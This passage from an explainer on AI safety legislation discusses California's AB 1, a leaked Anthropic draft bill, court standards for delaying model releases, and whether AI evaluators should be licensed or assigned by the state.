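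AB 1 comes closest to bank supervision. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explains that the state would assign the evaluators, so a developer couldn't choose a friendly one or dismiss a critical one. California's emergency services office could issue orders to contain a serious incident or to disclose information about it. Mowshowitz reports that the state's attorney general is a sponsor of the bill and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author. He expects that legislators will have to fix technical problems in it.

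Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that its wording on this was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the new wording still covers state rules on evaluators, it could override this part of AB 1.

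The draft's court standard would be difficult to meet. Zero Energy shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a hardened network, but that doesn't prove a catastrophe is imminent, because the danger depends on who uses the model and what safeguards remain. Court review helps protect against political misuse of the power to block models. A legislature could keep that protection and lower the burden of proof, for example by letting an agency delay a release for 30 days on reasonable evidence and requiring a court's approval for a longer delay.

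The case for licensing evaluators is that a law can require an audit without ensuring that the auditor is competent. A company could hire a consultancy with no experience of testing models and receive a clean report. A licence could set minimum standards for skills, security of confidential material and conflicts of interest. The case against is that the field has few qualified groups and, as Cotra argues, no settled methods. Requirements written today could exclude small research groups with better ideas, and a government can revoke the licences of evaluators it finds inconvenient.

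A licence also leaves developers free to pick the most lenient licensed firm. If the state assigns evaluators instead, developers lose that choice, and the state can check each evaluator's skills when assigning it. If Congress prefers to let developers choose, it could at least require evaluators to disclose their payments and ties, meet a basic security standard, and send the regulator every report in full.

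How well AB 1 works will depend on whether a company can redact its state-assigned evaluators' reports. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected but still kept most of the best evidence out of the published assessment.
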